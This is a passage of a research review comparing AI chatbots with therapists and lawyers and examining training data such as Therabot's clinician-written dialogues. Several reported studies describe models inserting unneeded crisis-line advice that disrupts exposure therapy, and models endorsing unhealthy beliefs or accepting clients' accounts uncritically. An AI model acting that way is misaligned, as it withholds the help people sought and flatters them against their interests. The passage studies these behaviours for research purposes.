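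Differences between texts also don't prove that models trained on them will behave differently. A model that learns to imitate counsellors doesn't have to reproduce the client's half of the conversation, so missing "mm-hm"s may do little harm. If the model only copies each counsellor turn, it also doesn't directly use whether the client felt better afterwards. A weak link between the counsellor's replies and the client's reactions would matter more in reinforcement learning, where a developer might score replies by a simulated client's reaction. If that client's mood improves towards the end of the session whatever the counsellor says, a careless reply at that point will score as high as a good one.

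## How models behave beside practitioners

Researchers test models by giving a model and a practitioner the same client, or by checking the model's replies against a treatment protocol. Models differ from practitioners in almost all of these tests, but not always in the same direction. Chatbots from 2024 gave more advice and reassurance than therapists and asked fewer questions, but in an August 2026 comparison, newer models asked questions more than twice as often as clinicians.

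### Advice, reassurance and questions

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) asked 17 licensed therapists to reply in writing to two scripted clients. One client had a relationship problem, and the other described depression, social anxiety and eventually suicidal thoughts. Seven chatbots, in the versions available in May 2024, answered the same messages. On average, a therapist asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while a chatbot asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. Therapists offered reassurance 0.2 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for the chatbots.

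The chatbots also wrote far more, about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. Per thousand words, they made fewer suggestions than the therapists (about 5 compared with 8) and asked for detail much less often (about 2 compared with 17). The chatbots gave more advice overall because they wrote more, but adjusting for length widens the gap in how often they asked for detail.

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on transcripts of CBT and related treatments from a library that mixes therapy sessions with training demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra read each conversation up to one of the clinician's turns, then wrote their own reply in the clinician's place. The models also led whole sessions with a simulated client. Another model sorted every turn by its purpose, and agreed with five psychologists about as well as they agreed with one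 another.

The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing the clinicians' sessions | Models leading simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information or meaning | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Reflecting or validating | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpreting | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Challenging a belief | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
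| Explaining psychology | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Practising a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Planning action | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

These models often kept asking questions after the client had given enough detail to move on, at points where the clinician had turned to something practical. They didn't rush into planning action, at least when continuing a clinician's session.

The models' instructions may explain part of this. They limited each turn to two sentences and one act, and described a single question as a valid turn. The one-act limit probably mattered little, because the clinicians averaged only 1.17 moves per turn. But the instructions also called for digging into specifics, which invites questions.

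A study with a similar design found nearly the opposite pattern. Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, had GPT-4o-mini write an alternative to each of 3,706 therapist turns from public videos of real and demonstration sessions. The model's instructions described reflections and affirmations as well as open questions, and allowed replies of up to 500 tokens. Where the two replies differed most, therapists tended to ask a direct follow-up question or close the session, while the model empathised and reflected first, at greater length. The two studies also differed in their models and treatments, so the instructions are only one possible reason for the contrast.

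The evidence that models challenge clients too weakly is also mixed. The models that Baldo and colleagues tested challenged clients about as often as clinicians did, but the psychologists agreed poorly on which turns counted as a challenge. Counting challenges also doesn't show whether they addressed the belief that mattered.

### Single replies and whole sessions

Models do very well when people judge one reply at a time. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated chatbots' answers to written questions above therapists' for clarity, encouragement and respect. In *Mind Companion* (2026), ten therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology student rated replies without knowing who had written them. An AI system's replies averaged 5.30 for overall quality, and a human therapist's averaged 3.52.

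These ratings are good evidence that models can write replies that professionals respect. But when a reply is rated in isolation, a question whose value depends on the client's answer gets little credit. A long, comforting message also does less harm when the conversation ends there than when the client still needs room to speak.

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compared whole sessions and found a different result. The human counsellors were volunteers on a peer-support website who had 25 to 40 hours of training in CBT techniques. They had also spent more than a year refining instructions for OpenAI's GPT models, testing them in 109 sessions in which they played the client and talked about their own lives. The researchers then took 27 real sessions that users had agreed to make public and fed the users' messages to the model, which replied in place of the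 volunteer. Three clinical psychologists, who were not told which sessions came from the model, rated both versions from 0 to 6 on each skill in a standard scale of CBT competence.

The model scored higher than the volunteers at setting an agenda (3.2 compared with 2.4), but lower at collaboration (2.9 compared with 4.1) and at guided discovery, which means helping clients reach their own conclusions through questions (2.5 compared with 3.9). The psychologists complained that the model lectured, chose the client's thinking error for them and proposed solutions without asking for the client's ideas. They also found that it endorsed unhealthy beliefs much more often than the volunteers did. One volunteer said that being validated is very different from being challenged in counseling.

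The design put the model at a disadvantage because users had written their messages to a human volunteer. They could not respond to the model's questions or correct its mistakes, which made collaboration hard to show. The models are also old now.

Both the model and the volunteer counsellors handled risk badly. When a user mentioned depression or self-harm, the model ended the session abruptly without suggesting other sources of help. The psychologists agreed that the model should not have continued beyond its competence, but one pointed out that it had abandoned a client who was already struggling with abandonment. The volunteers carried on without referring users to a professional, and one presented self-harm as a normal response to stress. In another session, neither the volunteer nor the model recognised the signs of depression when a user said "I'm worthless" and mentioned having nothing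 but drugs.

Interviews by fully trained clinicians show a similar division. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in a virtual psychiatric clinic. The experts scored higher than the best model for professional interviewing (4.25 against 3.72) but lower for expressed empathy (1.22 against 2.16). The models also matched or beat the experts on the appropriateness of treatment. On objective measures of clinical competence, however, even the trainees averaged 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialised medical model.

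### Exposure therapy and safety training

Kind replies can do harm in treatments that require the client to stay distressed for a while, such as prolonged exposure. People with post-traumatic stress disorder usually avoid reminders of the event, so they never find out that they can bear the memory. Retelling the event in therapy teaches them that they can. Grounding, which means directing someone's attention to their breathing or the room around them, helps in many other situations. During exposure, it lets the client escape the memory and so strengthens the avoidance that the treatment is meant to end.

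*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models interfere with exposure in this way. The researchers sampled 250 client turns from synthetic exposure sessions covering 20 types of trauma. GPT-5.4 sorted the turns into four levels of severity, from routine to imminent risk. Four models replied to each turn, and three other models judged the replies by comparing them with a reply from a system trained on the treatment protocol.

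In one scenario, a client is reliving a car crash and has rated their distress at 8. The car has just stopped spinning, the client is facing oncoming traffic, and they can't move or answer the person shouting to them. The reference reply asks for another distress rating, which keeps the client in the memory. Qwen 3.5 told the client "you are currently safe in this room with me" and suggested a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite directed the client's attention to their feet on the floor and recommended emergency services or a crisis line if they couldn't cope. Both replies are sympathetic, but they would take the client out of the memory at its most frightening moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged how overwhelming the moment was and told the client it was there with them. That reply received full marks for appropriateness, although a judge noted that strict exposure would include less commentary.

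All four models nearly always acknowledged the client's distress. On a scale from 0 to 1, three averaged almost 1.0 and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.91. The models scored lower on therapeutic appropriateness, also rated from 0 to 1, and those scores fell as severity rose.

| Model | Appropriateness: routine (12 scenarios) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) | Crisis-line flags | Replies with "you are safe" |
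|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2 | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 83 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 139 | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 50 | 1.6% |

The paper emphasises the sharp drop in scores to between 0.22 and 0.33 at the highest severity, but that result rests on six scenarios. With three judges, each model received 18 verdicts at this level, so one changed verdict moves its score by almost 0.06. A second table gives Sonnet 0.33 at this level instead of 0.72, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The decline across the 175 scenarios near crisis is smaller but much better supported.

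It is also doubtful that the six clients were at imminent risk. BN and colleagues define the category as acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, yet their example is a client recalling a past hostage situation in therapy. GPT-5.4 may have misclassified a memory as an emergency when it sorted the scenarios. Gemini made this mistake in 49 of the flagged cases, and in the hostage scenario it told the client to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. If a client were suicidal, a good therapist might well interrupt the exposure, so a low score on protocol adherence would not be a failure.

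The judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often disagreed. On a measure where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.872 on whether a reply acknowledged distress, but only 0.272 on whether it was appropriate. On false reassurance, they agreed no better than chance. Opus gave the replies an average of 0.52 for appropriateness, and GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. BN and colleagues found that Opus usually recognised the exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. Their argument for preferring Opus, the stricter judge, is good but untested, because no clinician scored the replies.

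BN and colleagues treat the phrase "you are safe" as a breach of the protocol, but Sonnet used it in about a third of its replies and still had the best scores, while GPT-OSS-20B almost never used it and had the worst. The judges must have based their scores mainly on something else, such as how far a reply pulled the client away from the memory.

Models produced every part of the test, including the clients, the reference replies and the verdicts. Clinical experts had validated the collection of sessions, but real clients in exposure therapy speak in much longer turns than synthetic ones, so a chatbot would have fewer openings to interrupt.

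### The same models in a different treatment

BN and colleagues repeated the test with 146 written CBT exercises, in which the model had to question an unhelpful thought and then offer a more balanced one. All four models did well, with overall scores of 0.93 to 0.96. The researchers then made 29 harder versions by adding statements of distress, such as a remark about thoughts of self-harm, to exercises on everyday subjects like housework and sleep.

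The pattern across models differed from the one in exposure therapy. Qwen and Gemini, which had often inserted crisis lines during exposure, added no safety material and kept overall scores of 0.95. Sonnet, which had hardly ever mentioned crisis lines, now drew a safety flag in 31% of cases, and its overall score fell to 0.84. GPT-OSS-20B left many exercises unfinished and fell to 0.74. For three of the four models, the paper's own figures contradict its description of the ranking and failure pattern as the same as in exposure therapy.

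Sonnet's behaviour may not have been a failure. It usually completed the exercise, acknowledged the remark about self-harm and checked on the client's safety at the end. The judges marked this down as interference, although many clinicians would be alarmed by a therapist who kept discussing housework after such a remark.

The instructions for the CBT test barred the models from mentioning crisis resources unless the client expressed imminent danger. Qwen and Gemini may simply have followed that rule. The paper's description of the exposure test doesn't include the models' instructions, so it is unclear whether they contained a similar rule or even mentioned exposure therapy.

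### Finding the missing facts in medicine and law

In medicine and law, advice given too early can be wrong because an important fact is missing. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, points out that patients don't always know which details matter, while most tests of medical models provide all the details at the start. In one example, a person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that leaving key information out of a case increased models' diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points.

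Models don't reliably ask for such information. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which used simulated patients based on health records, most models failed to ask about medical history more often than any other topic. They also tended to neglect allergies and often accepted unclear answers without following up. More knowledge only partly solves the problem. When *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) gave seven models extra medical and procedural information, they all made fewer errors, but none became error-free. One type of error was giving the patient the next step of a procedure before confirming that they had finished the current one.

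Law now has several tests of the same skill. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first asked 16 students to read about a real Chinese civil case and then describe it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the other students 68.1%. When three advanced models received consultations with essential details missing, they told the user so only 4.2 to 7.3% of the time, and they predicted the verdict without those details in 34 to 41% of cases.

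For the main test, the researchers built 432 simulated consultations from Chinese court judgments, each in a complete and an incomplete version, and told ten models to ask about missing facts when necessary. They measured how well the models' predictions agreed with the real verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 on the incomplete consultations without asking anything, 0.518 after asking questions and 0.646 when it had all the facts from the start. In a separate experiment, questions that failed to recover the missing facts lowered its score to 0.386, which was worse than asking nothing. Counting questions, as many of the therapy studies do, would not show whether the questions recovered the missing facts.

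*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on interviews with simulated clients from 461 Chinese and American cases. Each model had up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best overall, covered 84% of the relevant facts but made only 58% of the inquiries that legal experts had specified. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little, and these clients probably need a lawyer's help most. Some models also accepted the client's version of events without checking it and built a favourable legal argument on it.

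*PLawBench* (2026) penalizes a legal equivalent of suggesting a crisis line when it isn't needed. A model loses points if it keeps asking whether the other side will retaliate, or how the client feels, and doesn't ask about the contract and the payments.

LexPilot and DLawBench compare models with court records and experts' lists of questions, but neither has lawyers interview the same clients. A busy lawyer might also miss some of the listed questions, so the tests measure how far models fall short of an expert standard rather than ordinary practice.

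### Why models might behave this way

None of these tests can establish that missing conversations caused the differences. Training for safety and agreeableness, or the instructions a model receives, could produce much of the same behaviour.

The best evidence that safety training has an effect is the difference in crisis-line flags, which ranged from 2 for Sonnet to 139 for Gemini. The totals suggest that each flag is one judge's verdict, so one reply may account for up to three flags, but the gap is still very large. None of the four models' developers had a large public source of therapy sessions, so that lack can't easily explain why one model inserted crisis lines so much more often than another. The difference suggests an effect of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, but the developers don't disclose enough about their training data to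 check this inference.

The models also differ in size and ability. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, and its tendency to treat memories as current emergencies seems to come partly from poor comprehension. A stronger test would compare the same model before and after safety training, which BN and colleagues did not do, despite their paper's title.

Imitation could also account for some referrals. Members of the forum that Takizawa and colleagues studied often told one another to seek professional help, so a model could learn to recommend it from peer support posts alone. Safety training might then make this tendency stronger or more selective.

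It is hard to tell why a model is agreeable in therapy conversations. It may be imitating online supporters, who often validate one another, or it may have been trained on ratings from people who prefer replies that validate them. The legal evidence separates these two causes slightly better. Public court decisions regularly reject one side's account of the facts, so a model that had only learned to imitate them would be unlikely to accept every client's account. But lawyers' written arguments are also public, and they take the client's side.

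How a model is instructed also matters. Baldo and colleagues had models choose one therapeutic move from a menu before each reply. When the models continued clinicians' sessions, this reduced the share of turns with questions from 64.4% to 44.1% and doubled the share with reflections from 18.2% to 36.4%. Listing the same moves in the written instructions had little effect. The menu involved no retraining, so the models must already have been able to reflect more often than they did. Further training can also change a model's behavior without real sessions. In *TherapyGym* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a clinician's average rating of a model's CBT skills from 0.189 to 0.689 out of 1.

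Models rarely start a therapeutic exercise, and this is the evidence that best fits the missing-conversations explanation. When a human clinician had already begun teaching a skill, the models continued almost as often as the clinician did, in 7.6% of turns compared with 8.3%. When the models led their own sessions, the figure was 0.3%, and it rose to only 1.9% with the menu. A model that had seen few complete sessions might behave like this, because manuals describe an exercise more often than they show how a therapist gets from a client's complaint to suggesting one. But a model trained on ratings of single replies might do the same, since an exercise that takes ten turns to help looks unhelpful in the first.

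## Dialogue written by clinicians

If developers can't obtain sessions showing how a therapist gets from a client's complaint to an exercise, they can ask people who know therapy to write some. The best-known attempt is Therabot, a chatbot that the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began building at Dartmouth College in 2019. Their team tried three kinds of training conversation in turn, so the project is a rough natural experiment on training data. Jacobson described the early versions in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, and again on the podcast Depresh Mode, paraphrasing the models' replies from memory.

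### Forum posts and training videos

The team first trained its model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. It chose them because they were easy to get and because research on networks of cancer survivors had linked such contact to better mental health. When the researchers typed, "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?", the model replied that it felt depressed every day and could hardly get out of bed, and added, "I just want my life to be over."

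That reply is a plausible continuation of a forum thread, since people often answer a post about depression by describing their own. Training on raw threads doesn't teach a model to respond as the helper rather than the sufferer. Chandra and colleagues trained much newer models on condensed Reddit threads, and those models gave practical recommendations. The way Therabot's team prepared the forum data may therefore have mattered as much as where the data came from.

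Next, the team trained a model on thousands of videos made for teaching psychotherapy, in which a therapist works with a consenting patient or an actor. The new model's response to the same opening message was "Mm-hmm." If the researchers continued the conversation, its responses attributed their problems to their mother within about five turns, although nobody had mentioned her. Clinicians considered about one response in ten acceptable, meaning clinically appropriate and suited to the person.

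This result casts some doubt on the idea that models are poor therapists because they were trained on too little therapy. The videos showed professionals at work, and human trainees learn from them. Jacobson attributes the result to the change of medium. In person, a therapist's "mm-hmm" comes with a nod and encourages the client to continue, but in a chat window it is an empty reply.

The way language models learn could have made this worse. Suppose therapists say "mm-hmm" in 15% of their turns and never word any other turn the same way twice. "Mm-hmm" is then by far the most probable single reply, although therapists say something more substantial almost six times as often. A program that always picks the most likely reply would say "mm-hmm" constantly.

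Deleting the murmurs from the transcripts would have been easy, but the model would still have blamed people's mothers. A therapist who suggests that a client's mother is to blame has usually heard a lot about her first. A small model could learn that therapists often say this without learning what justifies it.

A clinic's recordings of confidential sessions would also be full of nods and murmurs, so they might have given Therabot's team much the same problem. Typed sessions, such as those from crisis lines and online counselling services, should suit a chatbot better. The failure of the videos is therefore weak evidence about confidential conversations in general, especially as some of the patients were actors.

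### Writing a session from a manual

The team then wrote its own conversations, based on manuals for psychotherapies that had succeeded in controlled trials. Researchers write these manuals before a trial so that different therapists will deliver the same treatment. Therabot's writers worked through them chapter by chapter, with each chapter usually covering one session, and selected the techniques that would work in a text chat, as most CBT techniques do.

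For each dialogue, the writers invented a patient with a particular problem and personality. They wrote the patient's messages and the reply they would want the chatbot to give to each one. Some patients had several connected problems. Jacobson's example on Depresh Mode is someone who drinks at social events to cope with anxiety, and who would get little from separate lessons on anxiety and alcohol. A second member of the team reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. The writers included postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, so not all were clinicians.

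The writers also departed from clinical practice on purpose. A psychologist may interview someone for three to six hours before starting treatment, but the team found that users wouldn't answer that many questions without getting something back. Therabot therefore starts working on a problem early. Faithful transcripts of intake interviews would have taught the model to delay that work.

Around May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, the team judged roughly nine in ten responses to be what it wanted. At that rate, a typical conversation would still contain mistakes. If each response has an independent 90% chance of being good, the chance that ten in a row are good is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

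The team spent the next two years trying to provoke harmful replies. Jacobson says almost any model not designed for safety will help a user who asks to lose weight, which is dangerous if the user has an eating disorder. The team also tested conversations about whether suicide can be ethical. When a reply fell short, the writers added dialogues covering the situation, and they continued until the testers stopped finding such replies.

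### What else changed between the versions

The rise from one good response in ten to nine in ten can't all be due to the data. Up to three years separated the versions, and language models improved quickly in that time. The team kept extending the written dialogues in response to the model's mistakes, but abandoned the forum posts and videos after they failed. It also judged the last model by the standard it had followed when writing the examples.

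The kinds of failure are better evidence than the rates, because better models alone would not explain why the mistakes matched the training data so closely. The model trained on forums wrote like a forum member, and the one trained on videos wrote like a caricature of a therapist. But these were small, early models, and Jacobson says even the one from 2022 would be "so tiny" by today's standards. Current models have already learned what a helpful chat reply looks like, so they might need far fewer written examples.

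Patients eventually used a different model from the 2022 one. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the team had fine-tuned two openly available models, Falcon and Llama 2, and that the team keeps the same data when it changes models. But Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. Jacobson's account is more specific and probably right. If so, the chatbot had learned from an enormous amount of web text, including public writing about therapy, before it was trained on the team's dialogues.

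### The 2025 trial

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (NEJM AI, 2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They recruited participants through online advertisements and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. The 95% who tried it sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it.

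Depression improved more in the Therabot group than on the waitlist. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waitlist. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. A five-point drop is considered clinically meaningful for a patient. The Therabot group's average drop exceeded that, but it was only 3.5 to 3.7 points larger than the waitlist's. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the better-known figure of a 51% reduction in the Therabot group's depressive symptoms, which doesn't subtract the improvement on the waitlist.

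The standardised effect at four weeks was 0.84 for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, but both intervals also include fairly small ones.

Jacobson compares these results to those of the best human-delivered psychotherapy. For depression, the paper's effect sizes were about 0.85 and 0.90, but the researchers calculated them from odds ratios. Dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of individual changes, which is closer to the usual method in therapy trials, gives about 0.6. That would still be a good result for four weeks of using a phone app, but it makes the comparison with expert therapists less convincing.

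Staff checked every message after Therabot sent it. Jacobson told the podcast What's Your Problem? that he read nearly all of them himself during the first half of the trial, usually within an hour. Software also estimated each user's risk, and if the estimate was high, it made an emergency button flash in the app and alerted the team. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

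Some of those replies contained medical advice, which nobody had planned for. Several participants described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease in detail and asked how to treat it, and Therabot answered instead of referring them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team contacted each of these participants and recommended that they see a doctor.

### Why the trial can't isolate the written dialogues

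To measure what the written dialogues contributed, researchers would have to compare Therabot with a version of the app that used the same underlying model but not the dialogues. The waitlist group didn't have the dialogues, but it also lacked the daily prompts, the hours spent putting problems into words and the staff who called when something went wrong. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so their expectations could have affected the scores.

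In *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter published by MindSite News, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network objected to the waitlist and to Therabot's developers running the trial. The second objection has become stronger because Jacobson and Heinz have since founded a company, Therabot Labs. The letter is less accurate in describing the waitlist group as doing nothing. People in that group were free to try other therapy, as Jacobson explained in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), and any benefit from it would have made Therabot's advantage look smaller.

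A chatbot can do better than no treatment without specially written therapy data. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. ChatMind's developers had adapted a general model mainly through instructions. On the depression questionnaire used in the Therabot trial, both chatbots did better than no treatment, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant.

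This small pilot trial can't rule out a moderate difference between the two chatbots. Participants weren't receiving psychiatric treatment, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session. On a second depression scale, neither chatbot did significantly better than no treatment. Even so, the trial makes it hard to attribute Therabot's advantage over a waitlist to its training data.

Later trials haven't settled the question. In July 2026, Dartmouth described several further Therabot trials as finishing or about to start, but gave no results. In one, listed as *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression*, researchers plan to give a version called Therabot-CALM to about 15 people with cannabis use disorder, with no comparison group. According to Veeva's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*, they will first interview the participants and fine-tune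 the model on their feedback. Jacobson also wants to compare Therabot with human therapists. That trial could show whether Therabot works as well as they do, but not how much of its success comes from the written dialogues.

Trials of other generative chatbots have found smaller benefits. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found an average effect of 0.21 on depression and no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and in a more cautious analysis, even the result for depression was compatible with no effect. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports no benefit for people who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Therabot's better results may be due to better training data, but its participants also had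 clinical symptoms, so they had more room to improve than people in some other trials.

### Clinicians who rate and correct

The clinicians who worked with OpenAI relied less on complete dialogues and mostly wrote or rated single responses, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In one comparison, they reviewed more than 1,800 responses from an updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

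In OpenAI's automated tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, the gains over the previous version of GPT-5 were larger. The share of responses that followed the company's written guides rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI wrote both the guides and the tests, so these figures mostly show that the model learned the behaviour the company had defined. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check. Neither comparison shows how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' example responses rather than from their ratings or other changes to the model.

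Experts can also write the criteria for a good answer and leave the wording to the model. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging responses to 5,000 health conversations, most of them artificial. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and another model decides whether a response meets it. The score for a conversation is

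score = (points for all criteria met) / (total of the positive points available)

Suppose a new mother writes that she feels worthless. A physician might award 8 points for asking about thoughts of self-harm and 4 for asking how long she has felt this way, and subtract 6 for promising that the feeling will pass. A reply that asks about self-harm but makes the promise would score 2 of 12 possible points, or about 17%.

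When HealthBench appeared in May 2025, OpenAI's best model, o3, scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% that August. Physicians who wrote answers without help from AI scored lower than the models. They could improve on responses from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models. The scoring favours long answers, which can meet more criteria, and busy doctors tend to write short ones. Still, if experts can no longer improve a current model's individual replies, developers may get more from asking them to judge replies than to write them.

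That result may not extend to whole therapy sessions. HealthBench scores only the last reply, and most of its conversations contain just one message from the user, so it has the same weakness as tests that score single replies to therapy clients. If a developer used criteria like these to score replies in reinforcement learning, the model could learn to neglect questions that help only later. PLawBench and DLawBench have similar expert-written criteria for law, but those projects use them to test models rather than train them.

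### The cost of writing everything by hand

Jacobson estimates that Therabot took about 100 people more than 100,000 hours over five and a half years, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. This total includes building and testing the system as well as writing. At an assumed $30 an hour, the work would cost $3 million, which is a small sum for a large AI company but a great deal for a university laboratory.

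Real sessions could take much less work per conversation, because therapists and clients produce them anyway. If correcting and de-identifying the transcript of a one-hour session took five hours, 100,000 hours would be enough for 20,000 sessions. But written dialogues contain no client's secrets, and a developer can reuse them whenever a better underlying model appears.

Therabot's team now has real conversations too. Judging by the trial's averages, participants sent about 26,000 messages, all typed to a chatbot, the format the training videos lacked. Heinz told Valley News that the team has never trained on conversations from its studies. It would need every participant's consent, and he doesn't think removing names would be enough to hide participants' identities. The team can use the conversations to find subjects its dialogues missed, but it still has to write the new examples itself.

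### Situations nobody thought to write

Written dialogues cover the situations their writers think of. Therabot's team stopped testing when it no longer found gaps, but participants then asked about sexually transmitted diseases. Even if testers hold 1,000 conversations without finding a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. That calculation assumes testers bring up the same subjects as users, which didn't happen with Therabot.

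A company with many users can look for rare situations in its logs. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Such a company can then ask clinicians to write or rate answers to the kinds of messages people really send, whereas a university team has to imagine many of those messages or wait for a trial to provide them.

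### Ideal sessions and ordinary ones

Clinicians who write both sides of a conversation may produce an idealized session. Like a model that scripts both parts, they know which technique comes next and can make the client say whatever leads into it. This may be an advantage for the therapist's side, since a chatbot should learn from good therapy. It is more of a problem for the client's side, because real clients misunderstand exercises, refuse to do them or change the subject.

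In the German e-mail counselling data from Steigerwald and colleagues, the conversations that counsellors wrote or role-played had almost the same mix of counsellor moves as the real ones. Practitioners therefore seem able to reproduce the kinds of things they say, at least in e-mail. But unlike many of the real conversations, none of the written or role-played ones breaks off early.

A manual also leaves out some of what therapists notice. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience who isn't involved in Therabot, told Valley News that he approved of basing it on CBT, but was concerned that therapists have to work out who the patient is before choosing a technique, partly from behaviour and emotion that the patient doesn't put into words. Writers can invent a patient with panic attacks, social anxiety and recurrent depression, as Therabot's team did with other combinations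 of problems. But a therapist has to discover the diagnosis, while writers usually know it before they start writing.

Ideal dialogues also never show a client who has just received a bad reply. A model trained only on such dialogues gets no examples of how to apologise for a misjudged remark or win back someone who has gone quiet, although it will make mistakes and need to recover from them. Therabot's writers partly made up for this by adding dialogues wherever the model failed. To cover recovery as well, they would have to leave the mistake in the conversation and write what a good therapist would say next.

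## Training on synthetic role-play

A language model can write practice conversations far faster than people can. *Roleplaying with Structure* describes a system that produced 2,090 counselling sessions in about four and a half days on four graphics processors, whereas Therabot's dialogues took a large team years. Developers fine-tune a model to imitate the counsellor's side of finished dialogues, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model talks to a simulated client and a second model scores the conversation. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own mistakes, although it sees only how a simulated client reacts to them.

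Both methods raise scores on counselling tests, but other language models assign most of those scores. Generated dialogues also seem to train a model about as well as real sessions that a model has heavily rewritten. It is still unknown whether they can train a model as well as complete real sessions.

### Imitating generated dialogues

Qi and Inaba had GPT-5.5 expand short Chinese dialogues into 10,964 full sessions using their planned sequences of moves. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on the counsellor's replies and compared it with nine public Chinese counselling models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored all ten from 1 to 5. When the models wrote the next reply in excerpts from professional books, the new model averaged 3.34 and the best rival, SoulChat2.0, averaged 3.24. In full counselling sessions with 100 simulated clients, the averages were 4.70 and 3.82.

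Training on long dialogues may have helped the new model sustain a session. But its lead was almost nine times as large with simulated clients as on the book excerpts, so part of what it learned may be how to talk to simulated clients. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3.5-9B without this training. SoulChat2.0 is based on Qwen2-7B, which is older and smaller, so the newer, larger base model could account for much of the lead.

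One result does suggest that models pick up habits from generated dialogues. SoulChat2.0 comes from the project that produced the Chinese corpus in which most counsellor turns end in a question mark. It scored 3.16 for open questions, compared with 2.55 for the new model. The judges rated how well the models asked questions, not how often, so the evidence is indirect.

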